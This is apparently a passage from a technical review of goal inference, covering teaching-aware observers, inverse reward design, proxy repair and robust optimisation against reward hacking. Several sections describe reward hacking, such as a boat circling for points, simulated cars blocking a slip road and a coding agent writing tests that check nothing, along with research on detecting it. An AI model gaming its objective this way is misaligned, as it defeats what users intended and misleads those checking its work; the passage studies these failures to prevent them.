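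People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which everyone knew were safe. They also returned to earlier squares more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the other group. An observer who considered only efficiency would see this as aimless wandering. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program, which does not model teaching, still recovered the true rewards better from the showing group.

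Both groups won about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. People had therefore chosen the more informative of several equally good routes, which is easier than giving up reward to teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues came closer to testing this sacrifice in *Communication in Action* (2021). Players lost 1 point for every step and 10 for every red tile. Green tiles threw them two squares forward with probability ¾ if the tiles were "strong" and ¼ if they were "weak". The 80 participants knew whether their green tiles were strong or weak, and those in the showing group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell.

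The showing group jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. Repeated safe jumps would have been enough for a partner who only counted how often the tiles worked. A partner learns more from a risky jump only by thinking about intentions. Someone who tries to leap over a red tile presumably expects to succeed, so the attempt is informative even when it fails.

The follow-up also measured what human observers learned. Some watched people doing the coloured-tile task and others watched people showing it. In half the conditions, observers were told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching someone show the task multiplied the odds of judging a colour correctly by 1.5, while being told about the intention to communicate multiplied them by only 1.14. In the jumping-tile task, which had 320 observers, the odds of a right answer more than doubled when observers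 watched someone showing the task, and being told about the intention made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation could do little to help when observers had only two answers to choose from.

Children's interpretation of an action mattered more in an earlier study by Butler and Markman, which Ho and colleagues analysed with their model. An experimenter put a block down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds later explored similar blocks more if the experimenter had first said "Look, watch this" than if the same movement had seemed deliberate but not meant for them. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

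### Literal observers, teachers and pragmatic observers

These experiments involve several levels of reasoning, each taking the one below it as given. The lowest level is a literal actor, who is noisily rational and just pursues the goal. A literal observer assumes it is watching such an actor, as Ramachandran and Amir's program does. P_literal(r | d) is the probability that this observer assigns to the reward function r after seeing a demonstration d.

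A pedagogic actor chooses demonstrations for their effect on the literal observer. In Ho and colleagues' first model,

P_pedagogic(d | r) ∝ P_literal(r | d)^α,

where a larger α means a more careful teacher. Someone who teaches the idea of an even number in this way would give 2, 18 and 202 as examples in preference to 2, 2 and 2, although both sets fit. Dragan and Srinivasa's legible robot is also a pedagogic actor, with a person as its literal observer.

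A pragmatic observer applies Bayes' rule to the pedagogic actor's choices. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics. If a friend says they ate some of the pizza, a listener infers that some is left, because a friend who wanted to be informative would have said "all" if none were left.

In Milli and Dragan's version of the grass example, the two routes are equally long. When grass is allowed, a literal actor takes each route half the time, so a literal observer who sees someone take the pavement assigns a probability of ⅓ to grass being allowed. If grass were allowed, a pedagogic actor would always walk on it to show that it was. A pragmatic observer who sees someone take the pavement therefore concludes that grass is forbidden.

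A teacher could go on to choose demonstrations for the pragmatic observer, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid the endless climb by looking for a fixed point, a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other. They assume that the person is noisily rational:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Here b is the robot's belief about θ, and Q is the pair's expected total reward. Because Q includes what the robot will do later with its new belief, the person values an informative action only as far as it leads to better help. The robot uses the same probability in Bayes' rule to interpret the action. This is circular because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and that interpretation depends on Q.

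The algorithm resolves this circular dependence by working backwards in time. At the last step the robot's belief no longer matters, so Q is just the immediate reward. At the step before, the value of each resulting belief has already been computed, so the algorithm can search for action probabilities and belief updates that are consistent with each other. It repeats this for each earlier step, with the robot always choosing the action with the highest expected Q under its current belief. The method assumes that the person sees the robot's next action before choosing their own and can work out what the robot believes.

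Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot helps a person cook without being told the recipe. In one case, the person wants soup but the robot starts out expecting salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot does not correct its mistake after seeing this, but a pragmatic robot that sees the same behaviour reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

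With four recipes, the success rates were as follows.

| How rational the simulated person was | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic robot and pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The robot had an exact model of the simulated person, which it would not have of a real one. There may also be more than one fixed point. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, blue for blue and red for red is a consistent code, but so is the reverse. People usually settle on the obvious code, but nothing in the algorithm favours it. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell studied a person who is still learning which of several options is best while a robot chooses for them. Using the person's actions purely as a code can give the best possible performance in that setting,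 but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the actions differently from how the person encoded them.

### Which wrong assumption costs more

A robot may not know whether the person it is observing is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan asked which wrong assumption is worse. A literal robot assumes the person is not teaching, so it learns less than it could from someone who is. If the robot is pragmatic, it assumes the person is teaching and mistakes ordinary behaviour for instruction when they are not.

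Their proof covers any game in which both players receive the same payoff. Write H₀ for the literal person, R₀ for the literal robot, H₁ for the teacher and R₁ for the pragmatic robot, and U for the payoff of a pair. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best reply to H₁, the second because a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does, and the third because R₀ is the best reply to H₀. Therefore, when person and robot are mismatched, a teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a pragmatic robot.

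The table shows the ranking in numbers for the grass example when grass is allowed half the time. Each number is the average squared probability that the robot assigns to the wrong answer, so lower is better.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 0.056 | 0 |
| Person who does not | 0.167 | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust, but their proof supports this less firmly than it first appears to. It compares a robot working with a teacher to a robot working with somebody else, and a robot cannot choose its person. A designer needs to know how much harm each error does with a given person. In the grass example, treating a teacher as a non-teacher adds 0.056 to the error and the opposite mistake adds 0.083, so the pragmatic robot is still the better choice if more than 60 per cent of people teach. In other games, misreading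 the teacher could be the worse mistake. For example, payoffs of 10, 5, 5 and 4 satisfy the ranking, but misreading the teacher lowers the payoff by 5 and misreading the non-teacher lowers it by only 1.

Their data are better evidence. They gave the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, and checked how often each picked the correct reward function out of eight. As expected, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were showing the task, although that difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot was designed for this situation, and its model used parameters that Ho and colleagues had fitted to those same people.

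Part of the reason is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those who were meant to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify.

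A mixed model, in which each action might or might not be teaching, described people much better but did not improve the pragmatic robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how this can happen. A person has goal A or goal B and can take one of three actions. The first occurs only with A, the third only with B, and the second is ambiguous because it occurs with both. The ambiguous action occurred in one of three observations with A and two of six with B. A model that gives it a probability of ⅓ under both goals makes the nine observed actions four times as likely as a model that gives it ⅔ under B. But when the robot has to infer the goal from the ambiguous action, the first model leaves it undecided, while the second favours B, which is right two times out of three.

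The worse model succeeds here because its error offsets another. The robot assumes that both goals are equally common, although B was twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the better model would do just as well. A designer can't count on errors cancelling out, but the example shows why a model that fits people's behaviour well is not enough reason to trust the goals a robot infers. Milli and Dragan suggest instead making robots simple enough for people to teach well.

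### More goals, partial views and the timing of corrections

A real assistant would face far more possible goals than eight reward functions or four recipes. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work that solved assistance games had used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, in small grids with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any computer to store a separate probability for each. *AssistanceZero* therefore replaces the exact methods used for small games with an approach that builds on techniques that made large games solvable and on models of human behaviour.

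In real situations, unlike in the original game, it is also true that neither player sees everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) gives the person and the assistant separate observations of the state. The person's private information then includes what they have seen as well as what they want. In the simulated kitchen, a person who doesn't add spinach might want soup, or might not have noticed the spinach. The reduction to a coordinator worked because θ was the only private information. It was meant to avoid the general problem of two players with private information, but games with separate observations are computationally equivalent to that problem.

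People also give information without choosing a demonstration. When a robot makes a mistake, a person may move its arm by hand. Most methods learn from where the person moves the arm, but when they step in is also evidence. If the arm was heading for the wrong hole in a board and the person waited until it had nearly arrived, the right hole is probably close by, because they would have noticed a larger error sooner.

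*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* tested this with 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into matching holes. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections, though it followed fixed paths, some deliberately wrong. A neural network learned to predict when people would step in, given the arm's movement and a possible goal. Bayes' rule then turned these predictions into probabilities for the goals.

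The network used seven features of the movement, including its legibility and how directly it headed for the goal. It was better at predicting whether people would step in than a version that used only the efficiency of the path, the usual basis for noisy rationality in this kind of work. This suggests that people also respond to other features of the movement.

The researchers then combined timing with where the person grasped the arm and the direction of their first push. For corrections within the first 90 per cent of the path, the combination estimated the goal better than either kind of evidence alone. When they included the last-minute corrections, it did worse than place and direction alone, because people who intervene that late usually grasp the arm close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because they nearly always released the arm almost exactly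 where the block belonged. Timing could still let a robot start helping before the person has finished the correction, but the researchers tested it only on recordings, not on a robot that responded as people moved it.

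## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward function as evidence (2017 to 2026)

A person can tell a robot what to do by writing a reward function instead of demonstrating the job. Robots usually maximise that function exactly as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants, much as it would a demonstration. The designer is now the actor, and the robot observes a single act, the designer's choice of one reward function out of all those the designer could have written.

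"Inverse Reward Design" uses the running example of an engineer called Alice, who builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. If it maximises her reward function as written, it may drive straight in. AI safety researchers call this a negative side effect. A related failure is reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. In one racing game, for example, a boat circled to collect points and never finished the race. In both kinds of failure, the proxy reward seemed adequate in the situations the designer had in mind but did not match the true reward.

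### The reward design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had earlier defined the reward design problem. It has four parts: the true reward r\*; a world model M̃, which is a Markov decision process without its reward function; a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from; and a model of what the robot will do in M̃ when given each proxy. The designer looks for the proxy that makes the robot's behaviour score highest on r\*. Singh and colleagues studied robots of limited ability, which sometimes do better with a reward function that differs from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the designer's ability as limited.

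In inverse reward design, the robot has to infer r\* from the world model, the available proxies, how it would behave under each, and which one the designer chose. The inference depends on where the designer expected to use the robot, because the same proxy can mean different things in different places. If an engineer tested a robot on the side of a volcano and gave lava a weight of zero, lava is probably harmless to that robot, whereas Alice's zero is not evidence of whether lava is harmful.

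The inference rests on the assumption that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. A robot therefore should not favour the reward function Alice wrote over another that would have made it behave the same way there.

### From a proxy to the true reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) might count the squares of grass, dirt and lava along the way. The true weights are w\* and the proxy's weights are w̃. They also assume that the designer expects the robot to follow Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model, in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely. Write φ̃ for the average feature counts of the behaviour that w̃ would produce in training. The true value of that behaviour is w\*·φ̃, and the probability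 that the designer chooses w̃ is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) = exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z̃(w\*).

This is noisy rationality again, but now β measures how good the designer is at choosing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true weights are w:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) × P(w) / Z̃(w).

The normalising constant Z̃(w) is the sum (strictly an integral) of exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have chosen, with φ̃ recalculated for each one. Dividing by it compares the chosen proxy with the alternatives. Suppose Alice had only two proxies, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and she chose the dirt proxy. Under one candidate for the true reward, the dirt route is worth 2 and the grass route 0. Under a second candidate, both are worth 10. Without the constant, and with β at 1, the second candidate would look about 3,000 times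 as likely as the first, only because it gives both routes high rewards. With the constant, Alice's choice has a probability of 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second.

This step confused one reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017), who thought the integral should run over true rewards. Bayes' rule does involve a sum over true rewards, but a program can ignore it because it is the same for every candidate. The program does have to calculate Z̃(w), which differs between candidates.

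There may be infinitely many possible proxies, and the program has to solve a planning problem to find φ̃ for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans for each and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate w itself among the proxies helped.

The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

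Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β.

The posterior is then the same as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with β in place of the number of demonstrations. Given n demonstrations whose average feature counts are φ̃, that method would weigh each w by exp(n w·φ̃), divided by the sum over trajectories raised to the power n. The robot therefore works out what it would do in training with Alice's proxy, and infers her goal as if she had demonstrated this behaviour β times. The better it thinks she is at reward design, the more demonstrations it assumes. Another of the NIPS reviewers called this interpretation "a pleasant surprise". It also shows how limited a proxy is as evidence on this account, because the robot learns only which behaviour is good in the training environment and ignores any other information in Alice's numbers.

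### Why the robot should not just average

The robot now has many possible reward functions and has to choose a path. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1. The direct path takes 2 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 4 steps and avoids it. Crossing a square of lava may add +10, 0 or −10 to the reward, and the robot initially considers these values equally likely. The training environment had no lava, so the lava count is zero for every trajectory there. Alice was therefore equally likely to choose her proxy under each of the three values, and observing it leaves their probabilities at one third each.

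| Value of lava | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 8 | −4 |
| 0 | −2 | −4 |
| −10 | −12 | −4 |
| Average | −2 | −4 |
| Worst case | −12 | −4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the direct path, just as it would if it treated Alice's omission of lava as a reward of zero. Its inference leaves the reward for lava unknown, yet it acts as though lava were harmless. A robot that compares the worst cases takes the detour.

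Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that averaging still gives the smallest expected loss if the prior is right. If lava were as often a treasure as a disaster, the direct path would be better on average. The argument for caution is that nobody has good reason to believe such a prior, and that a designer may mind losing the robot more than taking two extra steps. But a cautious robot's choice also depends on the prior. If the detour took 15 steps, its worst case would be −15, and the robot would cross the lava unless the prior also allowed for lava values below −13.

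One milder form of caution is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each route's mean score. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a program that learns from demonstrations knows the reward of every square but one. When it planned with the mean alone, it scored the route through the unknown square at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it went through. When it subtracted two standard deviations, the first score fell to 2.7 and it took the detour. In the lava example, subtracting a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to make the detour look better.

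### Worst compared with what

Rewards are relative, so adding the same amount to the value of every path should not change which path the robot takes. But when that amount differs from one candidate reward function to another, it can change the path chosen by planning for the worst case, though not the path chosen by averaging.

In the example, the detour was worth −4 whatever the value of lava. Suppose the designer instead measures both paths relative to the direct path, so that the direct path is always worth 0. The detour is then worth −12 if lava is +10, −2 if it is 0, and +8 if it is −10. Its worst case is now −12, so the cautious robot takes the direct path into the lava, even though the preferences between the two paths haven't changed. When the robot has only two options and is unsure which is better, it will always choose the one that serves as the zero point.

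A cautious planner therefore needs a sensible reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. The first gives the starting state a value of zero under every candidate reward function, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average feature counts from training, so the robot falls back on behaviour like what the proxy produced then. The third compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward function. The second did best in a preliminary test, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps closely except for the lava. The researchers expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

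They also had to decide whether to take the worst case once for a whole trajectory or separately at every step. Taking it at every step is more pessimistic in principle, because each step can have a different worst reward function, but it was much more reliable in practice. The program had only a limited sample of reward functions. With the step-by-step method, one of them was enough to show that lava might be terrible, while judging whole trajectories required a single sampled function that captured the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

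### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with a target to reach. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured how often a robot that took the proxy literally entered a lava square, and compared it with cautious robots that used either approximation.

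In the first two conditions, the robot had features that labelled the terrain. The test for side effects included a feature for lava, which never appeared in training. In the test for reward hacking, the robot had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps the first registered lava as grass and the second registered it as the target. A proxy that relied on the second sensor would send a literal robot to the lava. Inverse reward design gives equal weight to reward functions that rely on the first sensor, because they would have led to the same behaviour in training. A cautious robot therefore heads for terrain that both sensors register as the target. The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one in both conditions.

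The other two conditions were more realistic because the robot had no feature for lava. It saw each square as a list of 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain. The proxy was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear function of the raw numbers to these values, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square as grass, dirt or target, and assigned the rewards to its labels.

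With raw numbers, the results were similar to those with convenient labels. The robot avoided lava although it had no label for lava, because some of the reward functions that fitted the training behaviour gave lava's unfamiliar numbers a very low reward. With the classifier, every method did worse, including the literal robot. The classifier had to put lava into one of its three categories, and it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. The inference also became harder, because the robot had to use a linear function of the raw numbers to explain behaviour based on the labels.

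These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but the experiments did not test those assumptions on people. The researchers generated the proxies themselves, at random in the first two conditions and from fixed values in the others. One NIPS reviewer wanted to see a real problem with a human-written reward function. The comparison with the literal robot also cannot show how much inference and cautious planning each contributed, because that robot did neither.

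Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named several limits of their method. The program had to plan repeatedly during inference, which would be slow in complex environments. It also considered only linear reward functions. If terrain had been represented as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of those values would have come close to the true reward, so inference could not have found it. They also discussed two problems that later work took up. A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and real designers may make systematic errors.

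### Asking the designer

If the unfamiliar square in the example holds a pot of gold worth +10, the robot ends up 12 points worse off by taking the detour. It would do better to ask the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) let the robot ask the designer a series of questions, each offering a small set of reward functions to choose from.

In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the program to minimise the price, sees it choose a $6 flight with a layover, and adds a penalty for layovers. It then correctly picks a nonstop flight for $7, so she stops there, having forgotten about overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design cannot help, because it can learn from her final proxy only that the $7 flight is best. So the program prompts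 her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would buy the $6 flight, which is overnight, and the other a daytime flight for $8. She wants neither flight, but choosing the second reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain,

H(answer) − E[H(answer | r\*)],

where H is entropy, here a measure of how uncertain the answer is. The first term favours questions whose answers the program can't predict. The second removes questions that are unpredictable only because Alice herself could hardly tell the options apart.

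Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight shopping, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on navigation through a grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five questions, small questions chosen at random led to lower regret in new environments than choosing from the full set of proxies. Actively chosen questions did even better. A large set was better for the first question because it quickly identified the best behaviour. After that, the program could learn more only if the designer compared inferior options, which a designer with a free choice would never pick.

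In a second kind of question, the designer set the weights of one or a few features while the program fixed the rest. This worked even when the true reward also depended on combinations of features and the designer could adjust only the weights of individual features, as long as the program's model of the reward allowed for such combinations. When the program wrongly modelled the true reward as linear, its uncertainty fell but it still performed badly in new environments.

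The simulated designers answered according to the same model that the program used to interpret them, with β at 0.5 for both, so the results may overstate how well the method works. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the answers give no information about a feature that never occurs in training, because no choice of reward function can change how the robot behaves towards it there. Their questions can uncover a dislike of overnight flights, which were available in training, but not a dislike of lava, which Alice's first robot never met in training.

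### One proxy for each environment

Designers usually test a reward function in several environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment. The robot treats each one as evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the probabilities:

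P(w\* = w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ).

The researchers tested this on people in two studies. In the first, 30 participants used sliders to set the rewards for terrain in five grid maps. In the second, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase and a person's head and torso. All participants designed rewards both separately and jointly. To measure errors, the researchers showed participants the path that a hidden true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it.

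Across the two studies, designing rewards separately took 51.4 per cent less time on average than joint design and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Participants also found it much easier, with an average ease-of-use rating of 5.49 in the grid study, compared with 2.35 for joint design. Part of the reduction in regret might have come from treating proxies as evidence instead of taking them literally, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the jointly written rewards. This improved them, but separate design was still significantly better.

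Further studies, with 80 participants each, showed that the advantage of separate design depends on the number of maps and the terrain in each. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. Either approach was easy when each map contained only two, while a map with all five was as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. In another comparison, people took longer on maps where few reward functions produced the right path, but these maps led to less regret because getting one right gave the robot more information about the true reward.

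Participants knew which path they were aiming for, whereas a real designer often has to decide what good behaviour would look like. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the mean of the inferred rewards, so their robot was not especially cautious about terrain missing from every map.

### Systematic errors

The models described so far assume that a designer's mistakes are random. Real mistakes often follow a pattern, and the most common may be overlooking whole kinds of situation. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, start from how engineers work in practice. An engineer writes a reward function for a self-driving car, finds a traffic situation in which the car misbehaves, revises the function and repeats the process, perhaps even after the car is on sale. Their program looks for such situations in advance. It calculates which new environment would provide the most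 information about the true reward, shows it to the designer and prompts them for a revised proxy. It treats each revision as further evidence rather than as the final reward function.

The most informative environments tend to be those where the reward functions that are still plausible lead to different behaviour, and the current proxy often fails in them. He and Dragan tested the program with both simulated designers and robotics experts on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among obstacles and other vehicles. The program found difficult cases without any rules about where to look, and the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster.

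This fills the gap that Mindermann and colleagues left, as long as the simulator can produce the situation the designer forgot. Alice would have to include lava among the possible terrains before the program could show it to her. He and Dragan acknowledge that the robot can still fail if the world differs drastically from the environments available during development.

They also keep the earlier model of the designer as approximately optimal in each environment, so their method reduces one kind of systematic error but does not model such errors in general. Suppose an engineer always sets the penalty for passing close to cyclists too low and does not notice the result in simulation. Each new environment adds another proxy with the same mistake. Because the program treats these mistakes as independent, each new proxy raises the probability it assigns to the wrong penalty.

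### Repairing a proxy that fails in training

Inverse reward design also assumes that the proxy works in the training environment, but often it does not. In a standard traffic simulation, researchers reward self-driving cars for a high average speed on the motorway, and the cars learn to block the slip road so that no other cars can join. A robot that treated this proxy as the choice of a competent designer would conclude that the designer wanted the slip road blocked.

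Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction, g, to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

Their program trains a policy on the current reward and shows a person pairs of trajectories, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. The person picks the better trajectory in each pair. A neural network then learns g from these preferences, and the program repeats the process with the repaired reward.

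Many corrections would fit the same preferences, so the program has rules for choosing among them. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the program changes the rewards as little as possible. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the program favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's, because reward hacking often comes from proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly. The program relaxes both rules over time in case they are wrong.

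Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the method with several others on four simulations: the traffic task, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a small game about watering tomatoes. After two rounds of repair, it beat every alternative in all but traffic, where it equalled a method that learned a reward function from preferences alone. By the end it matched or beat every alternative in all four, and also beat the reference policy. When they removed the rules for choosing a correction, performance fell and became less stable.

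A program generated all the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, and the averages come from only three training runs. Real people would have to judge whole trajectories, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin simulation. When the researchers trained a new policy on the repaired reward for longer in that simulation, the patient's results eventually got worse. But the method requires less of the designer than inverse reward design does, because the designer has to recognise bad behaviour after seeing it but need not have written a reward function that avoids it.

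### Planning for every sufficiently similar reward

If nobody is available to answer questions, the robot can still plan for the worst, as in Lavaland, but it needs a way to determine which true rewards are plausible. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides one by calling a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. To avoid this, the paper proposes maximising the proxy with a penalty for departing from what the reference policy does.

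Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has the required correlation with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. They scale all rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. This also settles the question of the reference point, because the reference policy scores 0 whichever reward function is the true one. If a policy earns an average proxy reward of m, they show that its worst-case true reward is

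r m − √(1 − r²) × √(D − m²),

where D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's.

Suppose an ambitious policy has m = 2 and D = 13, and a modest one has m = 1 and D = 2. If r is 0.8, the ambitious policy's worst case is 1.6 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, which is below the reference policy's 0. The modest policy's worst case is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so it is the better choice. If r is 0.9, the ambitious policy's worst case is slightly better, at 0.49 compared with 0.46. It is therefore worth departing further from familiar behaviour to pursue the proxy when the proxy tracks the true reward more closely.

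In places that the reference policy never visits, the correlation puts no limit on the true reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The policy should therefore avoid these places, as with the lava, though it may also miss a pot of gold. To limit excessive caution, Liu and colleagues offer a second version that considers only weighted sums of known features, for cases where the designer knows which features matter but not their weights. It also identifies the weights that would hurt the policy most, so the designer can see where the proxy is vulnerable.

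The experiments used the four simulations from the repair study and a language-model task, where a small model supplied the proxy reward and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. Both versions had better worst cases than the earlier penalty method and were competitive with it on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is not very surprising, since the policies were trained for it. A more informative test on the traffic and pandemic tasks drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. The first version had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The second version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features it was not given in training.

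The method's weak point is r, because a designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot measure how well the proxy correlates with it. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This procedure does not require the true reward, but it does not establish the real correlation either, and the guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those the robot considered. The worst-case scores also exclude trajectories that entered states the reference policy never visits, where the worst case has no limit. Liu and colleagues reported separately how often each policy entered those states.

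*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats a proxy as a message that carries a limited number of bits of information about the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. An agent that acts at random is safe under the same conditions because it lacks the competence to bring about an extreme outcome. A robot that infers a mean reward from its designer's proxy and then maximises that mean would seem to face the same difficulty, since inference cannot recover what the designer never conveyed. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something of value.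 Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour may work partly by limiting capabilities, although the proof does not cover them.

### A prompt as a proxy

Most people who give goals to AI systems now do it in words. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compares a user's prompt to a proxy reward and the user's intention to the true reward. The prompt leaves out constraints the user took for granted and alternatives the user had already rejected. A coding agent asked to maximise test coverage may write tests that run every line of the program and check nothing. The agent has followed the prompt literally, as the racing boat followed its reward function.

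This is an analogy that the paper's experiments do not test. The experiments evaluate a small neural network that detects reward hacking in records of what agents did. But Belenky and colleagues suggest that such records could also help answer the inverse question of what the user left unsaid that made the hack the best response to the prompt. Someone could label each hack with the gap in the instructions that allowed it and build a collection of typical omissions. This might give inverse reward design a realistic model of the mistakes designers make, which it has lacked since 2017.

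This inference would be harder with prompts. Alice tried her proxy in a known environment and saw how the robot behaved, so the robot could work out what her choice achieved there. A user typically writes a prompt before seeing any result, and the agent has to guess which circumstances the user had in mind. It cannot calculate φ̃ until somebody specifies them.

Some recent work judges a reward function by the user's instruction instead. *RDA* (2026) describes a program that designs reward functions for a robot from a user's text or video. It defines a good reward function as one that produces behaviour matching the instruction, according to a scoring function. The user does not have to choose numerical weights, but the instruction replaces the true reward of the original problem as the standard. If Alice asks for a robot that reaches the target quickly and keeps off the grass, a robot that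 crosses lava to get there could still receive the highest score.

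## Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal (2015 to 2025)

An observer who infers a goal from behaviour faces two difficulties that better calculation cannot remove. First, many reward functions would lead a rational actor to behave in the same way. Second, real actors are not fully rational, and an observer who does not know what mistakes they tend to make will take those mistakes as evidence of what they want. In most of the research on these problems, the actor is a person and the observer is a program.

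### Different rewards, same behaviour

Each step in the row of five squares earns −1. Someone at square 3 who wants the red cup at square 1 earns −2 by going straight there and −4 by first stepping the wrong way. If every reward doubles, the totals become −4 and −8, and the person still goes left.

The rewards for individual steps can also change without changing behaviour. Suppose we add 10 to the reward for each step onto square 2 and subtract 10 from the reward for each step off it. The step from square 3 to square 2 now earns 9, and the step from square 2 to the cup earns −11. Every journey to the cup enters square 2 as often as it leaves, so the totals are still −2 and −4, and the person behaves as before. Yet judging by the new rewards alone, the person would seem to love square 2 and hate reaching the cup.

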